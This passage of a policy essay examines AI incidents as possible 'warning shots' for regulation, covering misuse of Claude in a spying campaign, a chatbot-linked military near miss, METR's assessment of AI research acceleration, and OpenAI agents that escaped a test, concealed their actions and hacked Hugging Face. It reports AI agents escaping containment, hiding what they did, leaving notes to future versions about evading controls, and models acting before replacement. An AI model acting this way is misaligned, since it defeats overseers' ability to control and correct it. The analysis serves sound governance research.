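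All three senators were Democrats, and Pentagon policy was moving in the opposite direction. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had released a strategy for using AI faster and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Such investigations can take many months, so the lack of an immediate policy change doesn't mean that everyone ignored the warning.

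### Getting used to it

One possible explanation for the weak response to the Mexican breach is that people had become used to reports of AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic had disclosed the spying campaign three months earlier, and Amazon's researchers had said a week before Gambit's announcement that a small group used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices. Such reports have since become routine. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists one hacking group for Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure and 37 group labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse.

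Research on climate change gives some evidence that people find gradual change less alarming. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed some people continuous data, such as average temperatures. They showed others yes-or-no data with equivalent underlying trends, such as whether a lake froze each winter.

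Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no data judged the impact of climate change to be greater, by 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the yes-or-no group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 61 per cent of the time. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that yes-or-no data creates an illusion of a sudden shift.

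The effect is moderate, and the experiments measured how serious people thought the change was, not whether they would support a law. Participants also saw decades of data at once, whereas normalisation happens as people live through a change. Frances Moore and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), which analysed more than two billion Twitter posts. People commented less on unusual temperatures as these became familiar, though the temperatures still made them just as unhappy. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on the previous two to eight years.

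Both kinds of evidence exist for AI. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models' hacking abilities had doubled in six months, which is one data point in a trend. The July 2026 break-ins settled the yes-or-no question of whether an AI agent had escaped a company's test and attacked someone else. That may be one reason the break-ins attracted more attention.

But normalisation can't explain everything. As far as Anthropic knew, the spying campaign was the first of its kind, so few people could have been used to such attacks. Six weeks after Gambit's disclosure, Anthropic announced Mythos, which changed US policy. If repeated reports of AI hacking had made officials indifferent, Mythos should have had less effect. It seems at least as likely that the earlier cases helped them take it seriously, which would fit the findings that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates.

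### An isolated mistake or a general problem

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished two ways of reporting a problem in the news. Episodic framing presents it through a particular event or person, such as one unemployed worker. Thematic framing presents it as a general condition with wider causes, such as a national rise in unemployment. In experiments reported in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he showed people different versions of television news stories and asked them who was responsible for the problem. Episodic stories tended to make viewers blame individuals, while thematic stories made them more likely to hold society or government responsible. The effect varied by issue.

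The ship incident fits either frame. The online summary of the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says an analyst misidentified the cargo, but the article itself attributes the error to the chatbot. A reader who blames the analyst might want better training, while one who blames the chatbot might want limits on military AI. The three senators framed the incident thematically, connecting it to the Minab strike and to Pentagon policy. The Chinese analysts quoted in Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) also used a thematic frame, but they proposed cooperation between China and the US.

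Congress also treated the spying campaign as a general problem, but mainly one of cybersecurity and China. The House Committee on Homeland Security's record of its December hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), shows that AI shared the agenda with quantum and cloud technology. A member who saw Chinese hackers as the problem had little reason to propose new duties for the American company whose model the hackers had misused.

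Episodic framing doesn't always prevent action. Coverage of the teenagers' deaths focused on particular children, but legislators still passed chatbot laws quickly. Those stories also included an obvious company to regulate. The framing may have affected how narrow the laws were more than whether they passed.

Some advice on preparing for warning shots cites Iyengar and Robert Entman for the claim that leading news outlets largely fix the frame within 48 to 72 hours. Their best-known work doesn't establish such a deadline. Iyengar's experiments measured what viewers thought soon after watching a story, so they can't show when a frame becomes hard to change. Entman's 1993 essay defines framing but doesn't measure its timing. His 1991 comparison of two airliner disasters found that US media treated the Soviet attack on a Korean plane as a moral outrage and the American attack on an Iranian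 plane as a technical problem. This is good evidence that frames matter, but it doesn't show that they become fixed within three days.

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, gives a reason to doubt the deadline. In two experiments, people received competing political messages days or weeks apart. Most gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. If legislators and their staff do the same, an early explanation could still matter a great deal in Washington. But seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, Senator Blumenthal was still arguing that it had been worse than the company first suggested.

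### Learning too late, or never being sure

All three events reached the public late, and outsiders had trouble checking what AI had done.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign | Detected in mid-September 2025 | November 13, 2025 | Anthropic, without naming victims |
| Mexican breaches | December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Late February 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed misuse, but two alleged victims denied a breach |
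| Chinese ship | Spring 2026 | September 18, 2026 | Anonymous sources only |

When news of an event is delayed, officials and companies get a head start on the public, which Birkland's definition of a focusing event rules out. CNN reported on the ship months after the planned operation, when there was no crisis to end and the House was about to leave for its recess.

The uncertainty differs from case to case. In the spying campaign, the hackers disguised which country they were in, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of who they were. The Mexican case left doubt about both the victims and the attackers. Early coverage described one hacker working for about a month, while later coverage described a small group active for two and a half months. In the ship case, it is hard to divide the blame between the chatbot's error and the analyst's failure to check it.

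A late warning can still prompt a response. Anthropic disclosed its agents' break-ins more than three months after the first one, yet the disclosure led to letters from Congress and a European inquiry. The company said plainly that its own models had attacked real organisations during its own tests. Clear responsibility may therefore make up for a delay, although the attention already on OpenAI surely helped.

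### The Lemoine effect

A weak warning can also make later ones less credible. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Most experts rejected the claim, and Google fired him the next month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call the wider problem the "Lemoine effect". The most easily alarmed people raise a concern first, when the evidence is poor, and others reasonably dismiss it. When better evidence arrives, the concern sounds like one that experts have already refuted.

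The Lemoine effect is about credibility, unlike normalisation, in which people may accept that every report is true and still stop reacting. Reports of the spying campaign were vulnerable to the Lemoine effect. Experts were divided over the claim that the campaign was a world first, according to a Live Science headline. A day after publishing its account, Anthropic corrected it to say that Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, rather than thousands every second.

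In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky cite earlier warnings in which AI models cheated on tests, lied, or tried to escape in laboratory settings. They describe the public reaction as a "collective shrug" and suggest that each case was easy to discount because the behaviour was rare or the test contrived. In August 2025 they predicted that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it "won't be news".

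Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and the story made news around the world. The prediction was too pessimistic about that step but may still be right about the next. Mythos is another counterexample. Despite doubts about Anthropic's earlier account, officials acted once other companies had checked what the new model could do.

Better evidence for the general idea comes from weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared US tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. False alarms are harder to identify in AI, however, because residents can see whether a tornado arrives, but people may argue for years over whether an AI warning was false or just early.

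An early failure does not always discredit a subject permanently. In April 2025, less than three years after Google fired Lemoine, Anthropic announced a research programme on whether AI models might have experiences that matter morally.

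## Events that have not happened yet: pandemic, infrastructure attack, job losses, automated AI research

Many people who work on AI governance still expect a larger event to achieve what the spying campaign and the Mexican breaches did not. The candidates that come up often are a pandemic, an attack on infrastructure, mass job losses, and AI taking over the work of AI researchers. They differ in who would notice them first and how confidently anyone could trace them to AI. The 2026 analysis that proposed the eight criteria for a warning shot assesses the first two and leaves the others to later work.

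### A pandemic that AI helped to cause

Doctors and health agencies would see the outbreak first, and they would probably find no sign of AI, because a pathogen designed with a model's help could look just like a natural one. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and about where the 1918 influenza began. Investigators would have to show that a person made the pathogen, and then that AI made a real difference to the work.

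The best evidence might be in an AI company's records. But a company may keep old conversations only if its safety systems flagged them as dangerous, and an attacker who got a model's help may well have evaded those systems. The attacker could also split the work between several accounts, or run an open model privately and leave no company records. A company that found the conversations would have strong reasons not to disclose them.

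The public might blame AI without proof, as many people settled on an origin for COVID-19 long before scientists could. That belief could be enough to make the event a warning shot, but it would be a weak basis for legislation if only one party's voters held it.

AI would also help to fight the disease. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine AI companies arguing after such an attack that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that the world urgently needed better AI for pandemic defence. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies could add that a smarter model would have noticed. Both arguments might work because they would have some merit. The eight-criteria analysis also predicts that governments would focus on preparedness, including AI that monitors gene synthesis.

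Soares and Yudkowsky support their pessimism with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more lethal. Experts could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the COVID-19 pandemic. Few scientists do the riskiest work, so banning it would have affected few people. Even so, by August 2025 there was little or no international coordination, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research.

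A foiled attack might do more for AI regulation than a successful one. Police would have a suspect and perhaps the chat records, and governments wouldn't be spending all their time on an emergency. But it would also frighten people much less.

### An attack on fuel, power or water

The public would immediately notice an attack on infrastructure that disrupted daily life. In May 2021, criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. They damaged nothing physical and never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended deliveries. Drivers queued to panic-buy fuel, prices jumped, and the White House stepped in. Colonial paid $4.4 million. Within three weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, ordered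 operators to report cyberattacks.

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more sophisticated than the Colonial Pipeline attack. In 2015 hackers broke into three electricity distributors and cut off about 230,000 customers for a few hours. The next year they briefly disabled a substation outside Kyiv, in an attack designed to do longer-lasting damage. Neither attack got much attention outside the security community. Disruption seems to matter more than technical severity, although the cases also differ in other ways. Colonial's customers were American voters, while Ukraine was already in conflict with Russia, and a few hours without power in Ohio might have drawn a much stronger reaction in Washington.

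An infrastructure attack would probably be easier to link to AI than a pandemic would. An intruder who works faster than any person could is probably using an AI agent, and a developer may recognise misuse of its own model, as Anthropic did in 2025. Confirmation can still be slow, and investigators have not confirmed that AI played a part in the cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026.

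The response would probably focus on defence. When Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign, it argued that the abilities the hackers had misused also made Claude crucial for protecting computer systems, and Trump's June 2026 order used much the same reasoning. If a hostile government attacked during a wider crisis, people would direct most of their anger at that government. They might turn against AI development itself only if disruptions continued and they stopped believing that AI-aided defence could keep up.

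### How the eight-criteria analysis grades these events

The analysis gives each event a pass, a fail or an "uncertain" on the first seven criteria. Its reasoning on the two civilian cases is roughly as follows:

| Criterion | AI-caused pandemic | AI-enabled infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since safeguards are imperfect and open models are improving | Plausible, since such attacks already happen without AI |
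| Timely | In doubt, because the emergency could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Plausible, unless defenders fix the weaknesses first |
| Visceral | Clearly | Clearly, if it interrupts an essential service |
| Sudden | Clearly | In doubt, because attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Clearly | In doubt, after years of warnings |
| Attributed to AI | A major weakness | Fairly likely |
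| Producing backlash | A major weakness | Unlikely, unless the harm is severe and continues |

The analysis also covers three military developments and gives reasons to doubt that any of them would turn people against AI. Commanders who use AI to choose targets faster mostly see its benefits, and much of their work is secret. Footage of armed robots confronting people would be shocking, but Ukraine's robots have already captured a position on their own, and its armed forces credit them with saving soldiers' lives. If AI-written software let one drone defeat ten, rival governments would probably want the software.

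Some of these grades are open to dispute. The grade for surprise, for example, depends on whether it refers to experts or the public. An infrastructure attack would hardly surprise experts, but they had also warned about such attacks for years before the Colonial Pipeline attack, and drivers still did not expect to find petrol stations empty.

I would also expect attribution to become less useful as AI spreads.

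According to the analysis, the next attackers of critical infrastructure will almost certainly use AI. Once nearly all hackers do, people will learn little more from hearing that a particular group used AI than from hearing that it used computers. But the low grade for backlash after a pandemic may be too pessimistic. Patients can accept a vaccine that AI helped design and still want strict limits on the models that helped make the disease.

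### Mass job losses

Workers and employers would see mass job losses directly, but everyone else would see them in monthly statistics that don't record why a job disappeared. Even a count of the layoffs that companies blame on AI could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than weak sales. But the count would miss cases where a company uses AI instead of replacing people who leave, and it would miss young people who can't find a first job.

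*Warning shots a theory* argues that job losses could create the political will to stop AI without any catastrophe. Job losses would affect more voters than a break-in at Hugging Face. But people who lose work to AI could ask for more direct remedies, such as income support, retraining or limits on AI in their own occupation. Stopping the training of stronger models would not bring their jobs back, because companies could keep using the models they already have.

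Gradual job losses also give the public time to get used to them. A recession might cause sudden alarm if companies cut many jobs at once and then used AI instead of rehiring, though politicians could still blame the losses on the recession.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Automating AI research could matter more than the other three events because faster AI research would leave less time to respond to everything else. It would happen mostly inside a few companies, with no outbreak or power cut to make it visible.

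The best outside look at automated AI research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

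METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

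The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from about 1.3 to 3. A year's worth of progress at the old rate would take about nine months at the low end and four months at the high end. Lorica notes that the result falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

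Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The company had the right to remove non-public information, and it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

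In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at publicly available models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

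### A threshold that few people noticed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

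In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

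This is a poor warning shot by the eight criteria. It was timely, and nobody doubts that AI was involved, but a disputed ratio in a partly redacted document is neither visceral nor sudden. AP (2026) covered the assessment the same day and summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary is easy to understand but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. It could also impress investors as easily as it alarms voters.

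Officials who believed the finding might try to slow AI development or to speed it up. Dario Amodei had given the same acceleration as his first reason for slowing down. But a government that thinks AI will soon improve itself has a strong motive to make sure its own companies reach that point first, and American legislators reasoned similarly after Sputnik. Legislators also can't check the evidence that Anthropic has redacted, as software companies could check the flaws that Mythos found, unless Congress demands the full version, which Mowshowitz suggests it should.

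### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The assessment had its clearest effect on forecasters. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its predictions within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

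They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their reasoning starts from METR's two main figures. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, they estimate that AI alone is multiplying the pace by about 1.7. (Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4 per cent. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

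| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each gain in model ability | July or December 2027 |
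| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less reassuring because several of the methods rely on recent data from one company. If METR's estimate is too high, some of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

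Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with the conclusions others drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and can't show how soon AI would surpass experts in other fields, where collecting data may be slow. This is a good objection to the forecast of when AI will surpass experts in every field, but a much weaker one to the forecast for AI researchers. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration comes from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training.

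In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

These dates matter for any window for action in 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures could not start before mid-2028, when nearly all the dates in the table will have passed.

### Whether superintelligence would give any warning

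Soares and Yudkowsky think the most important danger would never produce a warning shot, because an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive and learn from must therefore come from a much weaker system. Its failure will look manageable because people managed it, and developers can fix the particular fault, or blame whoever misused the model, and carry on.

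The writer Gwern made a related point about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Gwern argued that a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, and that what one person considers a warning, another will consider a minor, easily patched bug.

Even people who take a failure seriously may learn little from it. Soares and Yudkowsky say that AI companies respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. They contrast this with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967 and redesigned the spacecraft.

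Others reply that early, visible failures are likely because AI's abilities are uneven. A model might be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it can get away with it. Developers also retrain and replace models often, so a model with goals of its own might act before it was ready rather than wait to be replaced by a successor that didn't share them. Slow progress or a temporary stall would create more opportunities for such mistakes. The reply is weaker if a model expects to be able to pass its goals on, since it would then have less reason to act early.

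Events in 2026 partly support the reply. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face managed to escape a test but couldn't stay hidden, as we would expect if their abilities were uneven.

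But many people did treat the break-ins as manageable, as Soares and Yudkowsky would have expected. Both companies promised better safeguards, and Congress passed nothing. The case also shows how hard it is to tell a manageable failure from a worse one. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has proposed five levels of severity for losing control of AI. IST's *Q&A* (2026) explains that people can still reverse a Level 3 incident. At Level 4, they may start to lose that ability, and the AI may be concealing its actions, causing real harm and working against safety measures. OpenAI's agents concealed what they had done and caused some harm, but OpenAI stopped them, so an official could defend either level.

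The break-ins can't show what a much more capable system would do, because people only know about the failures someone detected. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models apparently made no effort to hide, yet the company missed the first incident for about three months.

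## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the AI cases. The day counts start from the public announcement or, for the chatbot deaths, from Megan Garcia's lawsuit. An official response is any action on the event by a legislator, regulator or government beyond commenting on it. A binding result is a rule or order that required more than handing over information. Earlier, less publicised responses may exist, so the day counts are upper limits.

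| Case | Type of trigger | Days to first official response | First binding result | Direction | Proposals ready beforehand | What closed the window or keeps it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) | Capability jump | About 120 (Italian order) | The same order | Governments: restraint. Companies: acceleration | Draft EU AI Act; US voluntary guidelines | Trump's return closed it in the US; EU rules remain |
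| DeepSeek R1 (January 20, 2025) | Capability jump | Within 14 (Taiwan's ban on official use) | The same ban; US chip licences after 79 days | Acceleration at home, restrictions on China | Chip controls dating from 2022 | Trump reversed course on chip sales |
| Chatbot deaths (October 2024) | Harm to named victims | About 100 (California bill) | California's SB 243, after about a year | Protection of minors | Draft rules from social media campaigns | New lawsuits and state laws keep it open |
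| Claude Mythos (April 7, 2026) | Capability jump | 0 (meeting with banks) | Export licence requirement, after 66 days | Defence and some restraint | Existing export law and testing bodies | Reviews continue under an unpublished framework |
| Agents' break-ins (July 21, 2026) | Warning shot | 2 (kill switch bill) | None | Investigation and defence | EU rules; probably a partly drafted US bill | EU inquiry and lawsuits keep it open |
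| Insiders' warnings (September 8, 2026) | Public statements | 2 (Senate talks) | None; voluntary accord after 21 days | Calls for restraint, then self-policing | Many bills, no agreed text | Disagreement, the recess and Trump's opposition; a new Congress may reopen it |
| Claude spying campaign (November 13, 2025) | Warning shot | 13 (request for testimony) | None | Defence | No concrete bill at the hearing | Attention faded, but similar ideas returned in June 2026 |
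| Mexican breaches (late February 2026) | Warning shot | Unclear | None known | None clear | None specific to AI | Alleged victims denied a breach |
| Chinese ship (September 18, 2026) | Near miss | A few days (senators' letter) | None | Investigation | None known | Any investigation could reopen it |

Two of the response times are misleading. The response time for Mythos is zero, but Anthropic had warned officials about it in March, so they had time to prepare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Italy's order followed a data breach that exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. The order was therefore partly an ordinary privacy case. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring after fixing several of the violations.

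The windows that stay open tend to have an institution that keeps returning to the subject, such as a court or the European Commission. Further incidents could also help keep a window open. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected attacks like the one on Hugging Face to become more common as models improve.

### Do executives act faster than legislatures?

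Mythos is the best example of the administration and regulators acting faster than Congress. On the day of the announcement, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve convened bank executives to warn them. Thirty-two House members wrote to the national cyber director's office 36 days later. When Trump signed his order on day 56, members of Congress had just released a discussion draft of a federal AI framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury. After DeepSeek, the administration restricted chips while Congress produced letters and a report.

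ChatGPT's launch fits the pattern less well. President Biden signed his order 334 days after the launch, but European negotiators agreed on the AI Act only 39 days after he signed. The chatbot deaths are a clear exception, because California enacted SB 243 while the Federal Trade Commission was still gathering information.

Congress and the White House seem to have responded to the break-ins at about the same time, but neither has since imposed a binding rule because of them. Two House members introduced the kill switch bill on the same day that *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was following the incident, though any member can introduce a bill.

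The cases better support a narrower claim, that officials who already have a legal power act faster than people who need a vote. Their actions may also have a weaker legal basis. The June controls on Anthropic were based on the idea that a company "exports" something when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Whether that counts as an export is unsettled, according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review.

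Executive decisions are also easier to undo. The Commerce Department lifted those controls after 18 days, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* therefore calls for legislation that would bind the next administration as well as this one.

### Does clear attribution matter more than the amount of harm?

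Governments responded to DeepSeek R1 and Mythos before either had injured anyone, so an event can prompt action without causing harm. The harmful events give some support to the idea that attribution matters more than the amount of harm. OpenAI's agents took far less data than the hackers in Mexico did, but within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping its controls. OpenAI had admitted what its agents did, while two of the alleged victims in Mexico denied any breach.

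The spying campaign is the main counterexample. Anthropic said plainly that hackers had used Claude, but Congress held only one hearing. Legislators could not regulate the hackers the way they could regulate the chatbot companies. Government action may depend more on whether legislators can regulate the responsible party than on how certain the cause is.

These cases can't show whether attribution matters *more* than harm. That would require events that differed in only one of the two, and no AI case combines very large harm with undisputed attribution. Chernobyl had both, so it can't be used to separate their effects either.

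### Does whoever holds a ready text and an office shape the outcome?

Three episodes from 2026 support this. In September, Senators Thune and Cruz could move a bill through the Senate but had no agreed text. Representatives Lieu and Moran had a text but didn't control the House's agenda. Neither effort has produced a law. The Commerce Department, which had an export regulation and an official who could apply it, acted three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

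The June executive order shows how much whoever writes the first draft can decide. Trump had planned to sign it on May 21 but reportedly postponed the signing after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds two notable differences between the drafts: a shorter review, though not the 14 days some in the industry wanted, and a consulting role for the commerce secretary.

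Just Security described the clause ruling out mandatory licensing as new in the signed order, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the May draft also had it. If that is right, the callers won a shorter review, but officials had given up on mandatory approval before the calls. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, regrets that the order made its framework voluntary. Anyone who wanted a mandatory framework needed to influence the draft before May 21.

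This claim can easily become circular. If we identify the decisive office only after the event, its holder will always seem to have shaped the outcome. A fair test would require naming that office beforehand. This would have been possible in September, when everyone knew who controlled the Senate's agenda and who could veto a bill.

### Do capability jumps push towards acceleration as readily as towards restraint?

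All three capability jumps led to both restrictions and efforts to compete. ChatGPT led to safety rules and to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. DeepSeek led American politicians to talk about winning and to restrict a rival's access to chips. After Mythos, the US government temporarily restricted two models, while the French company Mistral began developing a model for European banks that had no access to Anthropic's.

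The claim holds for companies in all three cases. Governments are harder to classify, but their responses to ChatGPT and Mythos could count as restraint and their response to DeepSeek as acceleration. If each direction were equally likely, exactly two of three jumps would lead to restraint 37.5 per cent of the time (3 × 0.5³). If restraint were four times as likely as acceleration, this would happen 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The three cases therefore barely help distinguish between these two possibilities.

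Warnings can also strengthen the case for acceleration. On September 21, after the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised that he would "only encourage AI". He left the Justice Department to rein in companies if necessary. CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to rely on lawsuits and opposed exempting AI companies from liability. In the same week, people also used Coxon's warning and the break-ins to argue for restraint. The people in power may influence the direction of a response more than the type of trigger does.

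### What nine cases can show

There are too few cases to estimate frequencies reliably, but one clear exception is enough to disprove a universal rule. SB 243 shows that executives don't always act first, and the response to DeepSeek shows that governments can respond before they see harm.

The cases also overlap, so it would be arbitrary to assign all of the political response to one row of the table. Senator Hawley began investigating the July break-ins two days after Coxon resigned. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he used the recent warnings to support his investigation. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes lawmakers as apparently responding to both events. That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had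 set safety rules.

The same problem arises in August. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working privately with companies on safety measures. But the June order had already set an August 1 deadline for its testing framework, so the White House would have been talking to companies anyway. The 2026 cases are perhaps better treated as one long episode with several shocks than as independent tests.

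Most of the cases are American, and nearly all of the responses came while Trump was president. His administration's dispute with Anthropic makes Mythos an unusual case. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models.

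The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember these events for their large or surprisingly small effects. A table of triggers leaves out laws that didn't follow a single sudden event, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of frontier models and were both signed in late 2025.

### How typical the cases are

Popchanovska and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, including 7,027 from the OECD. For each entry, they had a language model extract the responses described in one news article. The model found no response, or no actual AI incident, in 2,803 entries. It sorted the responses in 6,893 of the others into 32 types.

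Depending on the database, 33.5 to 44.6 per cent of the classified entries included a legal, regulatory or enforcement action. If none of the entries that the researchers couldn't classify included one, the share of all entries would be between 24 and 32 per cent. Official attention to AI incidents is therefore fairly common, at least for those that reach the news.

New rules are probably much less common. The same category includes lawsuits, criminal charges, investigations and fines, such as the $5,000 a judge fined two lawyers and their firm for citing cases ChatGPT had invented. In the OECD's database, 27 per cent of the classified entries involved action by regulators or governments, and 24 per cent involved courts or police. Neither figure separates new laws from the enforcement of old ones. The inquiries and lawsuits that followed the cases in the table seem typical, but the new policies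 that followed ChatGPT, Mythos and the chatbot deaths are probably unusual.

Even the figures for legal responses may be too high. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that journalists report lawsuits and fines more readily than repairs inside a company. The study also counts announced plans as responses, and it can count one incident several times if more than one database lists it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which collected its data separately, merged such duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Classifying the responses also takes judgement, and two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27 per cent of them.

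The databases collect harms and hazards, so they are a poor guide to capability jumps like DeepSeek R1. The study also doesn't measure how quickly officials responded or whether a response changed policy. To find out how often an incident leads to a new rule, researchers could follow a random sample of incidents for two years each, the period Birkland suggests for judging a focusing event.

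## How to build your own model of triggers and windows

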